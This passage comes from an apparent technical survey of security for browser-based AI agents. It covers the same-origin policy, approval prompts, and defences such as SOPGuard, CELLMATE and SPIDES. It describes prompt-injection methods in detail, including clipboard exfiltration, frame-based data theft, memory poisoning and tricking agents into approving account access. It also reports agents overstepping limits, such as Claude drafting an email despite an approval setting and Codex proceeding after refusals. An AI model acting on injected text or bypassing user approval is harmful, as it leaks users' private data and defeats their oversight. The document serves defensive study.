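The clipboard can also carry private data out of a page whose network access is tightly restricted. An injected instruction could make the agent add part of a confidential document to the text it copies, and the page's CSP wouldn't block the copy. The data leaves only when the user pastes it elsewhere or another page reads the clipboard, so this is much less reliable for an attacker than a network request. But a user who pastes a long answer into a public forum may not notice an extra paragraph.

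### Extensions with clipboard access

CORS-loosening extensions do not change these rules, although they can increase the amount of other sites' data that the agent has available to copy.

An extension can request clipboard permissions separately from its access to websites. In Firefox, `clipboardRead` lets an extension read at any time, without user activation or the "Paste" menu. Firefox has refused `readText()` calls from extensions that lack this permission. In *Enable showing "Paste" button for `navigator.clipboard.readText()` when called from Addons*, mbrodesser proposed showing these extensions the same "Paste" button that web pages get. The `clipboardWrite` permission lets an extension copy without the usual gesture, according to advice to developers in another Mozilla bug thread. Chrome has extension permissions with the same names.

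An extension can pass this access on to a page. A participant in jrmuizel's thread pointed to sample code in which an extension reads the clipboard and passes the contents to a website. With such an extension, the agent in the ten-second example could read the clipboard in Firefox after its activation had expired, without the user seeing a menu. As with extensions that relay network requests, the user depends on the extension to check which page is making the request.

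## Asking the user to approve each action

Browsers ask the user before a page contacts the local network and, in some cases, before it reads the clipboard. They don't ask before a page sends a request to a public server, so a developer who wants the user to approve each of an agent's requests has to build that prompt into the page. Extension agents and agentic browsers have their own prompts. These prompts can look alike, but different software enforces each one, and what a refusal blocks depends on that software.

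### Who enforces the answer

| | Browser permission prompt | Dialog drawn by the page | Prompt from an extension or agentic browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user approve? | One capability for one site, such as local network access for agent.example | Usually one action | Often everything the agent does on one site |
| Who enforces the answer? | The browser | The page's own code | The extension or the browser's agent software |
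| What does a refusal stop? | Any code in the page from using that capability | The model's tool call | The agent's action, but not the scripts of the site it is visiting |

In a page-hosted agent, the developer can put the question inside the function that runs the tool:

```
async function fetchTool(url, options) {
  const allowed = await askUser(url, options);
  if (!allowed) return "The user refused this request.";
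  const reply = await fetch(url, options);
  return await reply.text();
}
```

The model can't bypass the approval prompt, because it only returns a tool call as text and this function turns that text into a request. An injected instruction may cause the model to propose a harmful request, but it can't make `askUser()` return true.

Other scripts in the page don't have to use `fetchTool()`. An analytics script at agent.example can call `fetch()` directly, and the user sees no dialog. So can JavaScript that the model writes, if the agent has a tool that runs it in the page. The user might approve "run this script" once, and the script could then make 50 requests. A page-drawn dialog therefore suits a developer who trusts all the code in the page and worries only about what the model has read.

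### Co-do's three settings

The file agent Co-do puts a permission check between the model's tool calls and the user's files. Its README (Kinlan, *Co-do*) lists 20 file operations, and the user can set each one to "always allow", "ask" or "never allow". The WebAssembly tools have separate settings. Destructive operations default to "ask".

If a user always allows `open_file`, chooses "ask" for `edit_file` and never allows `delete_file`, the agent can read the whole folder without interruption, needs a click for each edit and can't delete anything. But Co-do also has a `write_file` tool that replaces a file's entire contents. If the user always allows it, the agent can erase a document's contents without deleting the file. The user has to work out what each tool can do, which isn't always obvious from its name.

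When the model requests several operations at once, Co-do waits 50 milliseconds to collect them and then shows a single dialog. This saves clicks, but the user could overlook one bad edit in a list of ten. Users can also turn on desktop notifications for approvals that come up while Co-do is in a background tab. A user who returns from other work to respond may not remember what the agent was doing.

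### Asking before the browser opens a connection

A page can also ask the question and leave the browser to enforce the answer. Willison (2026), in *CSP Allow-list Experiment*, built a demonstration that works like this:

1. An app runs in a sandboxed frame whose Content Security Policy permits connections only to listed origins.
2. The app calls a modified `fetch()` to contact an origin that isn't on the list, and the browser blocks the request.
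3. The modified function reports the blocked address to the surrounding page.
4. The page asks the user whether to add the origin to the list.
5. If the user agrees, the page updates the policy and reloads the app.

A hostile script in the frame could bypass the modified `fetch()`, but the browser would still block its request, without asking the user. This arrangement is therefore stronger than `askUser()`, which has no effect on code that doesn't call it.

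However, the user approves more than the request that triggered the dialog. In Willison's screenshot, the app tried to fetch records from the wildlife site iNaturalist. The dialog shows only `https://api.inaturalist.org`, while a message log on the page shows more of the address, including the start of the query string. If the user clicks OK, any script in the app can send any request to that origin while the origin stays on the list. Reloading also interrupts the app, so an agent partway through a task would need to save its progress first.

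### Site permissions in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the browser extension. In the newer side panel's manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website or refuse. In the older panel, Claude starts with a plan that lists the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works on those sites by itself and asks before using others.

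In the automatic mode, which is the default in the newer panel, Claude checks its own actions and blocks any it considers unsafe. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* adds that this check can include the latest screenshot and that Anthropic can keep a copy. The third mode skips all approvals.

A permanent approval for a site covers more than the task the user had in mind. If a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site" so that Claude can summarize their webmail, Claude may also archive messages there without asking. Claude still needs separate approval for some actions, including downloading a file and entering potentially sensitive information. The guide also lists actions that Claude is never allowed to take, such as making purchases and permanently deleting emails.

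That list includes "Completing instructions from emails or web content". Ordinary code can detect a download, but deciding whether an action came from the user's request or from text on a page takes judgment, which a prompt injection is designed to mislead. The guide is also inconsistent. It says Claude doesn't pause to ask in the mode that skips approvals, but elsewhere says some actions need explicit permission in every mode.

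Other products' settings can be misleading too. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The browser console showed that the software had marked the request `approvalRequired: false`, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, and it opened Gmail freely.

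### What the user has to see

Suppose a page-hosted agent proposes this call:

```
fetch("https://mail.example/inbox?folder=all", {
  method: "GET",
  credentials: "include"
});
```

To judge a request like this, the user needs several pieces of information:

- **The full address.** Private data can be in the query string, so "mail.example" alone isn't enough.
- **The method and the whole body.** A `POST` may change something on the server, and one sentence from a confidential document may be in the middle of a long message.
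- **Cookies.** The request may act with the user's login. The dialog can show that the code asks for cookies, but a page at agent.example can't see whether the browser has any for mail.example or will send them.
- **The final destination.** A server can redirect the request to an address that the dialog never showed. The developer can prevent this by setting `redirect: "error"`, which makes redirected requests fail.

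Even a dialog with all these details can't show the user what the agent will be able to read. If the user clicks Allow in an unmodified browser, it sends the request but withholds the reply from the agent. If an extension that loosens CORS is active, the same click may let the agent read the inbox.

The dialog looks the same in both cases, so a user who installed the extension months ago to read public pages may not realize that clicking "Allow" now permits much more.

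A prompt can also be accurate without telling the user what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. On the web, the user similarly can't tell from `POST /api/sync` what the server will do.

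### Whether people read the prompts

Research from before agents existed gave reason to doubt that approval prompts work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them, and that people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool. But 76.6% of survey respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or gain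 greater privileges.

People may overestimate their own care, so measurements of behaviour are more useful than self-reports. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

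Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic review the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, which could explain much of the poor overall result. Low stakes don't as easily explain why testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or selected "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

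In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and another saw only the actions a model had flagged. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, much as Co-do's users do for tools.

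| Group | Prompts per person | Share of prompts for unrequested actions that users approved | Share of unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Saw what a model flagged | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The group that set rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Selection may explain some of the high approval rate, since participants who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions. But the last column includes the actions that "never" blocked, and the group still did worst.

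Yan's participants weren't spending real money, and some may have thought the lounge pass was a good idea. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the results are a warning for designs like Co-do's, because choosing "ask" protects users only if they later refuse the right requests.

### Thirty requests to six origins

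When the user is asked for approval affects both how many prompts they get and what they never see. Suppose a user has a confidential budget open at agent.example and asks the agent to compare office chairs. The agent makes 28 `GET` requests, 20 to four shops and eight to a forum that accepts anonymous posts. All five sites let the page read their responses.

The agent follows an instruction injected into one forum page. It posts part of the budget to the forum, where the attacker can read it, and then the rest to attacker.example. That makes 30 requests to six origins. Both posts are simple requests, so CORS doesn't stop the browser from sending them.

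| Policy | Prompts | Requests sent without a prompt if the user approves the rest | Does the user see the forum post first? | Does the user see the post to attacker.example first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 30 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Ask once per origin | 6 | 24 | No | Yes |
| Always allow | 0 | 30 | No | No |

Asking the user to approve every action shows them every request, but the harmful requests come after 28 harmless ones. Participants in Yan's study who answered every prompt spent about eight seconds on each, so 30 prompts would take about four minutes. The user could have visited some of the shops themselves in that time.

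Asking once per origin reduces the 30 prompts to six, which take under a minute at the same pace, and an unfamiliar name like attacker.example is easier to notice among them. But the user approved the forum so that the agent could read it, and the agent then used that approval to publish there.

If the page instead asked once for each combination of origin and method, the user would see seven prompts, including one for each harmful post. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a more detailed version of this idea with 16 people. Yan explains that its system, ConLeash, reuses an approval only when the tool and its arguments stay within certain limits. For the chair task, an approval might cover only `GET` requests to a shop's product pages.

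Approving each HTTP method separately doesn't help if the attacker controls one of the shops. The agent could put the budget in the query string of a `GET` request, and the user's earlier approval would cover that request. The developer would also need to limit the query string, for example to a product number.

### What approvals are good for

Asking for approval lets each user decide, which is useful because fixed rules can't always determine what the user wants. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would block a specialist travel service that one user wants to use, while another user might not want to share the details with anyone, including airlines.

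Asking for approval is most valuable before actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. If the agent changes text on the screen, the user can change it back. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) also classifies sending a network request as irreversible, because the sender can't recall it. This applies to a `GET` request that contains private data as much as to a `POST`, so developers shouldn't assume that every read request is harmless.

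People also seem to engage more with some questions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may dislike the proposed work rather than see a danger in it, but the higher rate at least suggests that they read the plans. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the finished result. Confirmation at the end would also be too late for a network request, which would already have been sent.

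Approvals can also produce an audit trail. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% of the practitioners they surveyed wanted a lasting record of what agents had done. Claude in Chrome keeps a history of permissions, and Co-do saves tool activity with each conversation. If data leaks, the user can check the record to see which password to change. To be useful, the record should contain the full request, not just the name of the tool. A log that a page keeps in its own browser storage is weak evidence if the page runs untrusted scripts, because those scripts can alter it.

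### Rules that need no answer

A fixed rule gives the same result however many requests the agent makes, and it works when the user is away. In the chair example, a Content Security Policy that lists the four shops and the forum would block the post to attacker.example without asking the user. The policy can't distinguish a `GET` from a `POST`, but the page's tool function could block posts to the forum. A server or browser that checks agents' HTTP requests could apply a similar rule.

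Vardanyan (2025) argues in *Building Browser Agents* that code should enforce an agent's safety limits because a model's judgment is too unreliable. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable when the agent can reach a user's bank, email and company systems. The same argument applies to approval prompts, because a tired user's judgment about when to click Allow is also unreliable.

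Refusing one action may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal another way. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had set. If a user refuses the post to attacker.example, the agent might try to send the budget through a search tool instead. A rule that keeps the budget out of every outgoing request would cover both routes.

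However, somebody has to write these rules. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. None fully achieved all three.

Iqbal's INTACT, a system for agents that browse other sites, combines fixed rules with a few requests for the user's approval. INTACT shows the model one page element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't influence a decision about the checkout button. Ordinary code then checks that the element can do what the model proposes, and the user has to approve any action on an element that a third party created or changed.

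On 1,091 real web pages with added attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. INTACT's restrictions disrupted 3.7% of tasks. An attack that got through could at most trigger a request for the user's consent, which the user would still have to recognize as an attack and refuse. The refusal rates in Anthropic's study suggest that users are more likely to do so if they haven't already answered 50 other prompts.

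## Tests of the same-origin policy in browsers with built-in agents

A page-hosted agent can't normally read the user's webmail, because the browser hides other sites' responses from the page's code. An agentic browser deliberately gives its agent that access, because people want the agent to work across several sites using the user's logins, and to do this it has to see pages much as the user does.

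In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues give the example of a user who has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another. The user asks BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to email a summary of the article. The agent reads the first tab, sends the text to a model and enters the model's summary in Gmail.

When an agent carries text between a news site and Gmail, the news site's code requests nothing from Gmail, so CORS does not apply. The browser's own software reads one page and types into the other, passing the text through the model's context. An attacker can exploit this with a malicious page that gets the agent to copy text from another site. The same-origin policy's protection then depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

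### What seven agents could read and do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026. They included Claude for Chrome, although it is an extension. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested agents with pages about a fictional person called Alice. One page described her as liking cats, and a frame inside it, from a different origin, described her as liking horses. An agent that mentioned horses when asked about Alice's favourite animals had read the cross-origin frame. Other tests covered open tabs, hidden text, passwords, typing, instructions written in a page, and memories of earlier chats. The researchers counted a capability as present if the agent showed it once, and they repeated failed attempts at least three times in new chats.

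| Agent | Reads a frame from another origin? | Reads tabs from other origins? | Types into pages when the user asks? | Followed the test page's instructions? | Uses past chats in other tabs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
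| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |

Every agent saw the personalized version of a page, as the logged-in user would. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password the user had typed, even though the page displayed it as dots. Only Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript in a page, including in frames from other origins.

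A "No" in the table can mean that the agent can't do something or that its model refused to. Firefox's limit is clearly built in, because when the user clicks "Summarize page", Firefox sends the model the text of the outer page and leaves out any frames. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini could have followed the test page's instructions, but their models refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used a very simple injection, and a better one might have worked.

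### Three kinds of attack

An attacker needs three things to steal data across origins: an agent that can read the private content, a successful prompt injection, and a way for the agent to pass the content on. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that contains a malicious advertisement in a frame. If the agent follows an instruction in the advertisement to enter the summary in a form inside the frame, the form automatically submits the summary to the attacker.

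Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this attack on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test pages. They also made the reverse work, with a malicious outer page stealing data from a site in a frame. The reverse attack is less realistic because the private site has to allow other sites to frame it, and the browser has to send the site's cookies when it loads the frame. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other conditions for data theft, but the researchers did not find a prompt injection that worked on them, though they were not trying to develop sophisticated ones.

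An attacker can also make the agent act on another site, such as by submitting a form. In a demonstration with Claude for Chrome, instructions in a frame led the agent to change the text of the outer page, which had a different origin. Claude made the change only after the user confirmed it in the chat, so the test showed that the agent could change a page across origins but did not demonstrate a complete attack.

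The third attack plants false information in the agent's memory and needs no injection. A phishing site could give a false telephone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognize the site as a fake during the visit but later repeat the number without remembering where it came from. Near the end of the experiments, Comet used information from many of the test pages to correctly list animals that Alice liked, which shows that it combined memories from different sites.

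### Capability, risk and the companies' replies

The agents that could do the most were generally the most exposed. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky and also the most limited, according to two University of Washington researchers. Reading alone is less dangerous. Edge's agent, for example, freely read tabs from different sites but couldn't type into any of them, so an attacker would have needed another way to get the data out.

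Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn most strongly against Claude for Chrome because it can run JavaScript in any page. They also recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Microsoft, which makes one of the safer products in the study, partly funded the work through gifts. The researchers have published their test pages and prompts, so others can check the results.

The researchers told all seven companies about the findings more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack. The paper lists Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity as not having replied, but according to the university's later account, Perplexity also declined the report.

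Google's Agent Origin Sets design is meant to limit Chrome's agent to sites relevant to the task. Google says the agent can read some of these origins but not act on them, and can do both on others. If a frame's origin is in neither group, the model doesn't receive the frame. Yet Chrome's agent did read frames from another origin in the tests. The software that controls access may have classified them as relevant, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how it does this or how well it resists malicious input. Google Cloud also describes a separate model that can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal. This model receives only metadata about the proposed action, which should make it harder for text on a page to influence it.

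### Approving access on the user's behalf

An agent can cause serious harm without copying any private text. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to summarize a page. A short note on the page linked to an access request and presented it as an obstacle to the work. The agents followed the link and approved the request, which gave an outside application access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the agents registered an attacker's address to receive the account's billing events.

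The attack succeeded in all 73 runs, with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When the page had a harmless note instead, the agents did not take the action the attack aimed for in any of 92 runs. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorize access, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval screen still succeeded.

As with Page Agent, the usual defences against forged requests don't help, because the agent submits the service's real form. Hossen instead had the server compare each request with the application, account or address named in the user's task. This check rejected the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs and allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. The test server had no login and never asked for confirmation outside the page. A real service that asks for the password again before granting access might stop some of these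 attacks without this check.

### How SOPBench counts a violation

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents carry data between origins. In the main tests, the user first has the agent handle private information on one site, such as a bank or an airline. The user then gives the agent an ordinary task, such as replying to a Reddit comment, on a second site where an attacker has planted an instruction to disclose that information.

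A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted into the second site, so the test misses partial leaks. A person who copies and pastes the data doesn't violate the policy, because the policy exists to prevent transfers the user hasn't authorized.

The benchmark combines ten kinds of private site with five kinds of destination, using mostly synthetic pages. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers. They ran each combination 100 times in each of the three open-source browsers and three times each in Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand. Atlas leaked the private data in 99 of its 150 runs.

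Results for the same browser varied widely with the injected text and the destination site. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS copied data from a personnel system to Reddit in 3% of runs when the researchers wrote the injected text by hand, and in 49% after another model had repeatedly revised it. On Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole form, even the handwritten text succeeded in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private site.

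The benchmark also has a test without an attacker. The page contains a frame from another origin, and the user asks the agent to summarize everything on the page and write the summary in a text box on that page. BrowserOS copied text from the frame in every run. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the user practically asked for the transfer, and many private sites don't allow other sites to frame them. When the agent visited two ordinary pages one after the other, with no injected text, it never leaked anything.

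### SOPGuard: asking before data changes origin

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, keeps a record of where the agent's information came from:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, the model works out which labelled text it used. The result inherits those labels.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
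4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

Without the second step, the system would label each new text with every site the agent had visited, and the user would face constant false alarms. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 assigned labels accurately even with ten sites in the conversation. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, made more mistakes. The researchers also tried to mislead the model about the labels, as an attacker could, but had little success.

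In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero. It made no statistically detectable difference to the number of tasks completed, but tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer and required extra model calls. A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so this result depends on users refusing the right requests, which is far from certain if they see many prompts. SOPGuard's check also applies when the agent types text into a page. A check on typing alone would miss data that an agent sends by opening an address containing it.

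SOPGuard also allows data flows that stay within one origin. Detectors that try to recognize malicious pages aren't reliable enough to cover these cases. Wang and colleagues tested five, and none had both few missed attacks and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed almost no malicious pages but flagged 44% of harmless Google Forms.

### CELLMATE: checking what the agent asks a site to do

In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) control the agent's HTTP requests. They argue that rules about clicks are too easy to get around. When they blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site and clicked the result. A click at a given point on the screen could also mean almost anything, whereas a `POST` to GitLab's address for SSH keys adds a key that lets someone access the user's code.

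CELLMATE needs each site to publish an "agent sitemap", which lists requests and what they do. The site's developers or another trusted party also write policies, such as one that allows purchases up to a set price. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's task and selects the sites and policies it needs. It is given no web pages at this stage, so injected text can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then blocks requests that the policies don't allow.

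The models that Meng and colleagues tested chose the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in each category. They were less accurate on details such as a spending limit, and got between 81% and 97% of shopping tasks fully right.

To test the blocking, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, including deleting a project and adding an attacker's SSH key. The policies for the user's task allowed only reading and writing issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. It slowed page loading by 7.25% to 15%, a small delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

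But all 12 attacks required an action that the policies prohibited. CELLMATE doesn't track where data came from, so an agent allowed to comment on an issue can put private text in the comment. It also doesn't check messages sent over WebSockets. Meng and colleagues wrote the 51 entries in their GitLab sitemap by hand, and other sites would have to write and update their own.

### SPIDES: tracking both secrecy and trust

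Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that origins are the wrong unit for controlling an agent. One social network can hold a user's private email address, their public profile and a stranger's malicious message at the same origin. A transfer between sites can also be what the user wants.

SPIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data and restricts what can happen to it. The user lists the sites they trust, and those sites label parts of their pages to show whether the text is trustworthy and who may read it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

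The agent's main model at first receives placeholders instead of untrusted or private text. It can have a second model, which has no tools, process the hidden text. If the main model needs the text itself, SPIDES reveals it and then restricts what the agent can do. Once the agent has received untrusted text, it needs the user's approval to make any click on a trusted site that might use the user's account, or to send private data to a site that isn't allowed to have it.

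The researchers built 28 linked test websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate the worst case, the test software in most of the attacks let the attacker choose a model's next actions once the model had read the attacker's text. SPIDES still stopped every attack with all five models tested, while between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard.

SOPGuard did so much worse than in its own evaluation partly because many of these attacks stayed on one site or made the agent do something harmful without moving data between sites. One attack used a direct message telling the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile on the same social network. It worked in all 25 runs with SOPGuard and in none with SPIDES. SOPGuard also asked for approval in all 25 runs of a harmless price comparison, because the agent had to carry a product name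 from one site to another, while SPIDES asked in only four.

Over the full set of ordinary tasks, though, SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Agents using SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of tasks, depending on the model. With some models, this was lower than the rate for an unprotected agent. With others it was higher, partly because hiding passwords from the main model avoided refusals by the provider's safety filters. Model calls cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly twice as much as without protection.

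The perfect security result assumes accurate labels and a user who always recognizes an unsafe request. Websites don't currently provide the labels, so SPIDES would be hard to use on the open web. SPIDES also lets the agent send private data anywhere if nothing untrusted has influenced it, so an agent that makes a mistake could still send a document to the wrong site. Because SPIDES identifies readers by origin, it can't always distinguish a private message to a friend from one to a stranger on the same service.

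### Which failures a page-hosted agent shares

The table covers an agent at agent.example that handles the user's documents and follows an injected instruction. The right-hand column applies when an extension exposes private responses, either by allowing cookies or by relaying requests.

| Failure seen in agentic browsers | With default browser rules | With a CORS-loosening extension |
|---|---|---|
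| Reading a page open in another tab | No | Not the tab itself, but the agent can request the same address and may receive the user's private version |
| Reading a password typed into another site | No | No |
| Carrying private text from one site to another | Only text the first site shares or the user supplies | Yes, for any response the agent can read |
| Approving an access request on another site | Only if that site has weak defences against forged requests | Possible if the login cookie goes with the request and the server doesn't check which site sent it |
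| Publishing private data on the same site | Only if the agent runs in that site's own pages | Also on other sites where it can read data and submit forms |
| Repeating false information from an earlier page | Yes | Yes, from more sites |

The default rules prevent the most serious failures because they keep private text from reaching the model, no matter how thoroughly an attacker has manipulated it. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, none of the built-in agents that could read across origins had a comparable guarantee.

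The same-origin policy doesn't provide complete protection. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) describes attacks that ordinary page code can attempt with or without an agent, including XS-Leaks, which use side effects of browser features to learn about data on another site, and clickjacking, which tricks the user into clicking another site's hidden buttons. These attacks generally reveal or achieve much less than an agent that can open and read the user's inbox.

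An extension that loosens CORS brings back the central weakness of agentic browsers, because the agent can then fetch a private page from one site and a malicious page from another into the same model context. The agent still can't see or click in the user's other tabs unless the user has also installed something like Page Agent's extension and given the page that extension's token.

The page-hosted agent keeps one advantage, because its page's Content Security Policy can stop it from sending the inbox text to an unlisted server, unless the extension bypasses the policy. A built-in agent can type the same text directly into the attacker's page, where the attacker sets the policy.

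A developer who expects users to install such an extension could also use SOPGuard's approach. The agent's tool code already handles every response the model receives, so it could record each response's origin and ask the user before sending anything derived from that response to a different origin. Like an approval dialog that the page draws itself, this check would cover only the agent's own tools.
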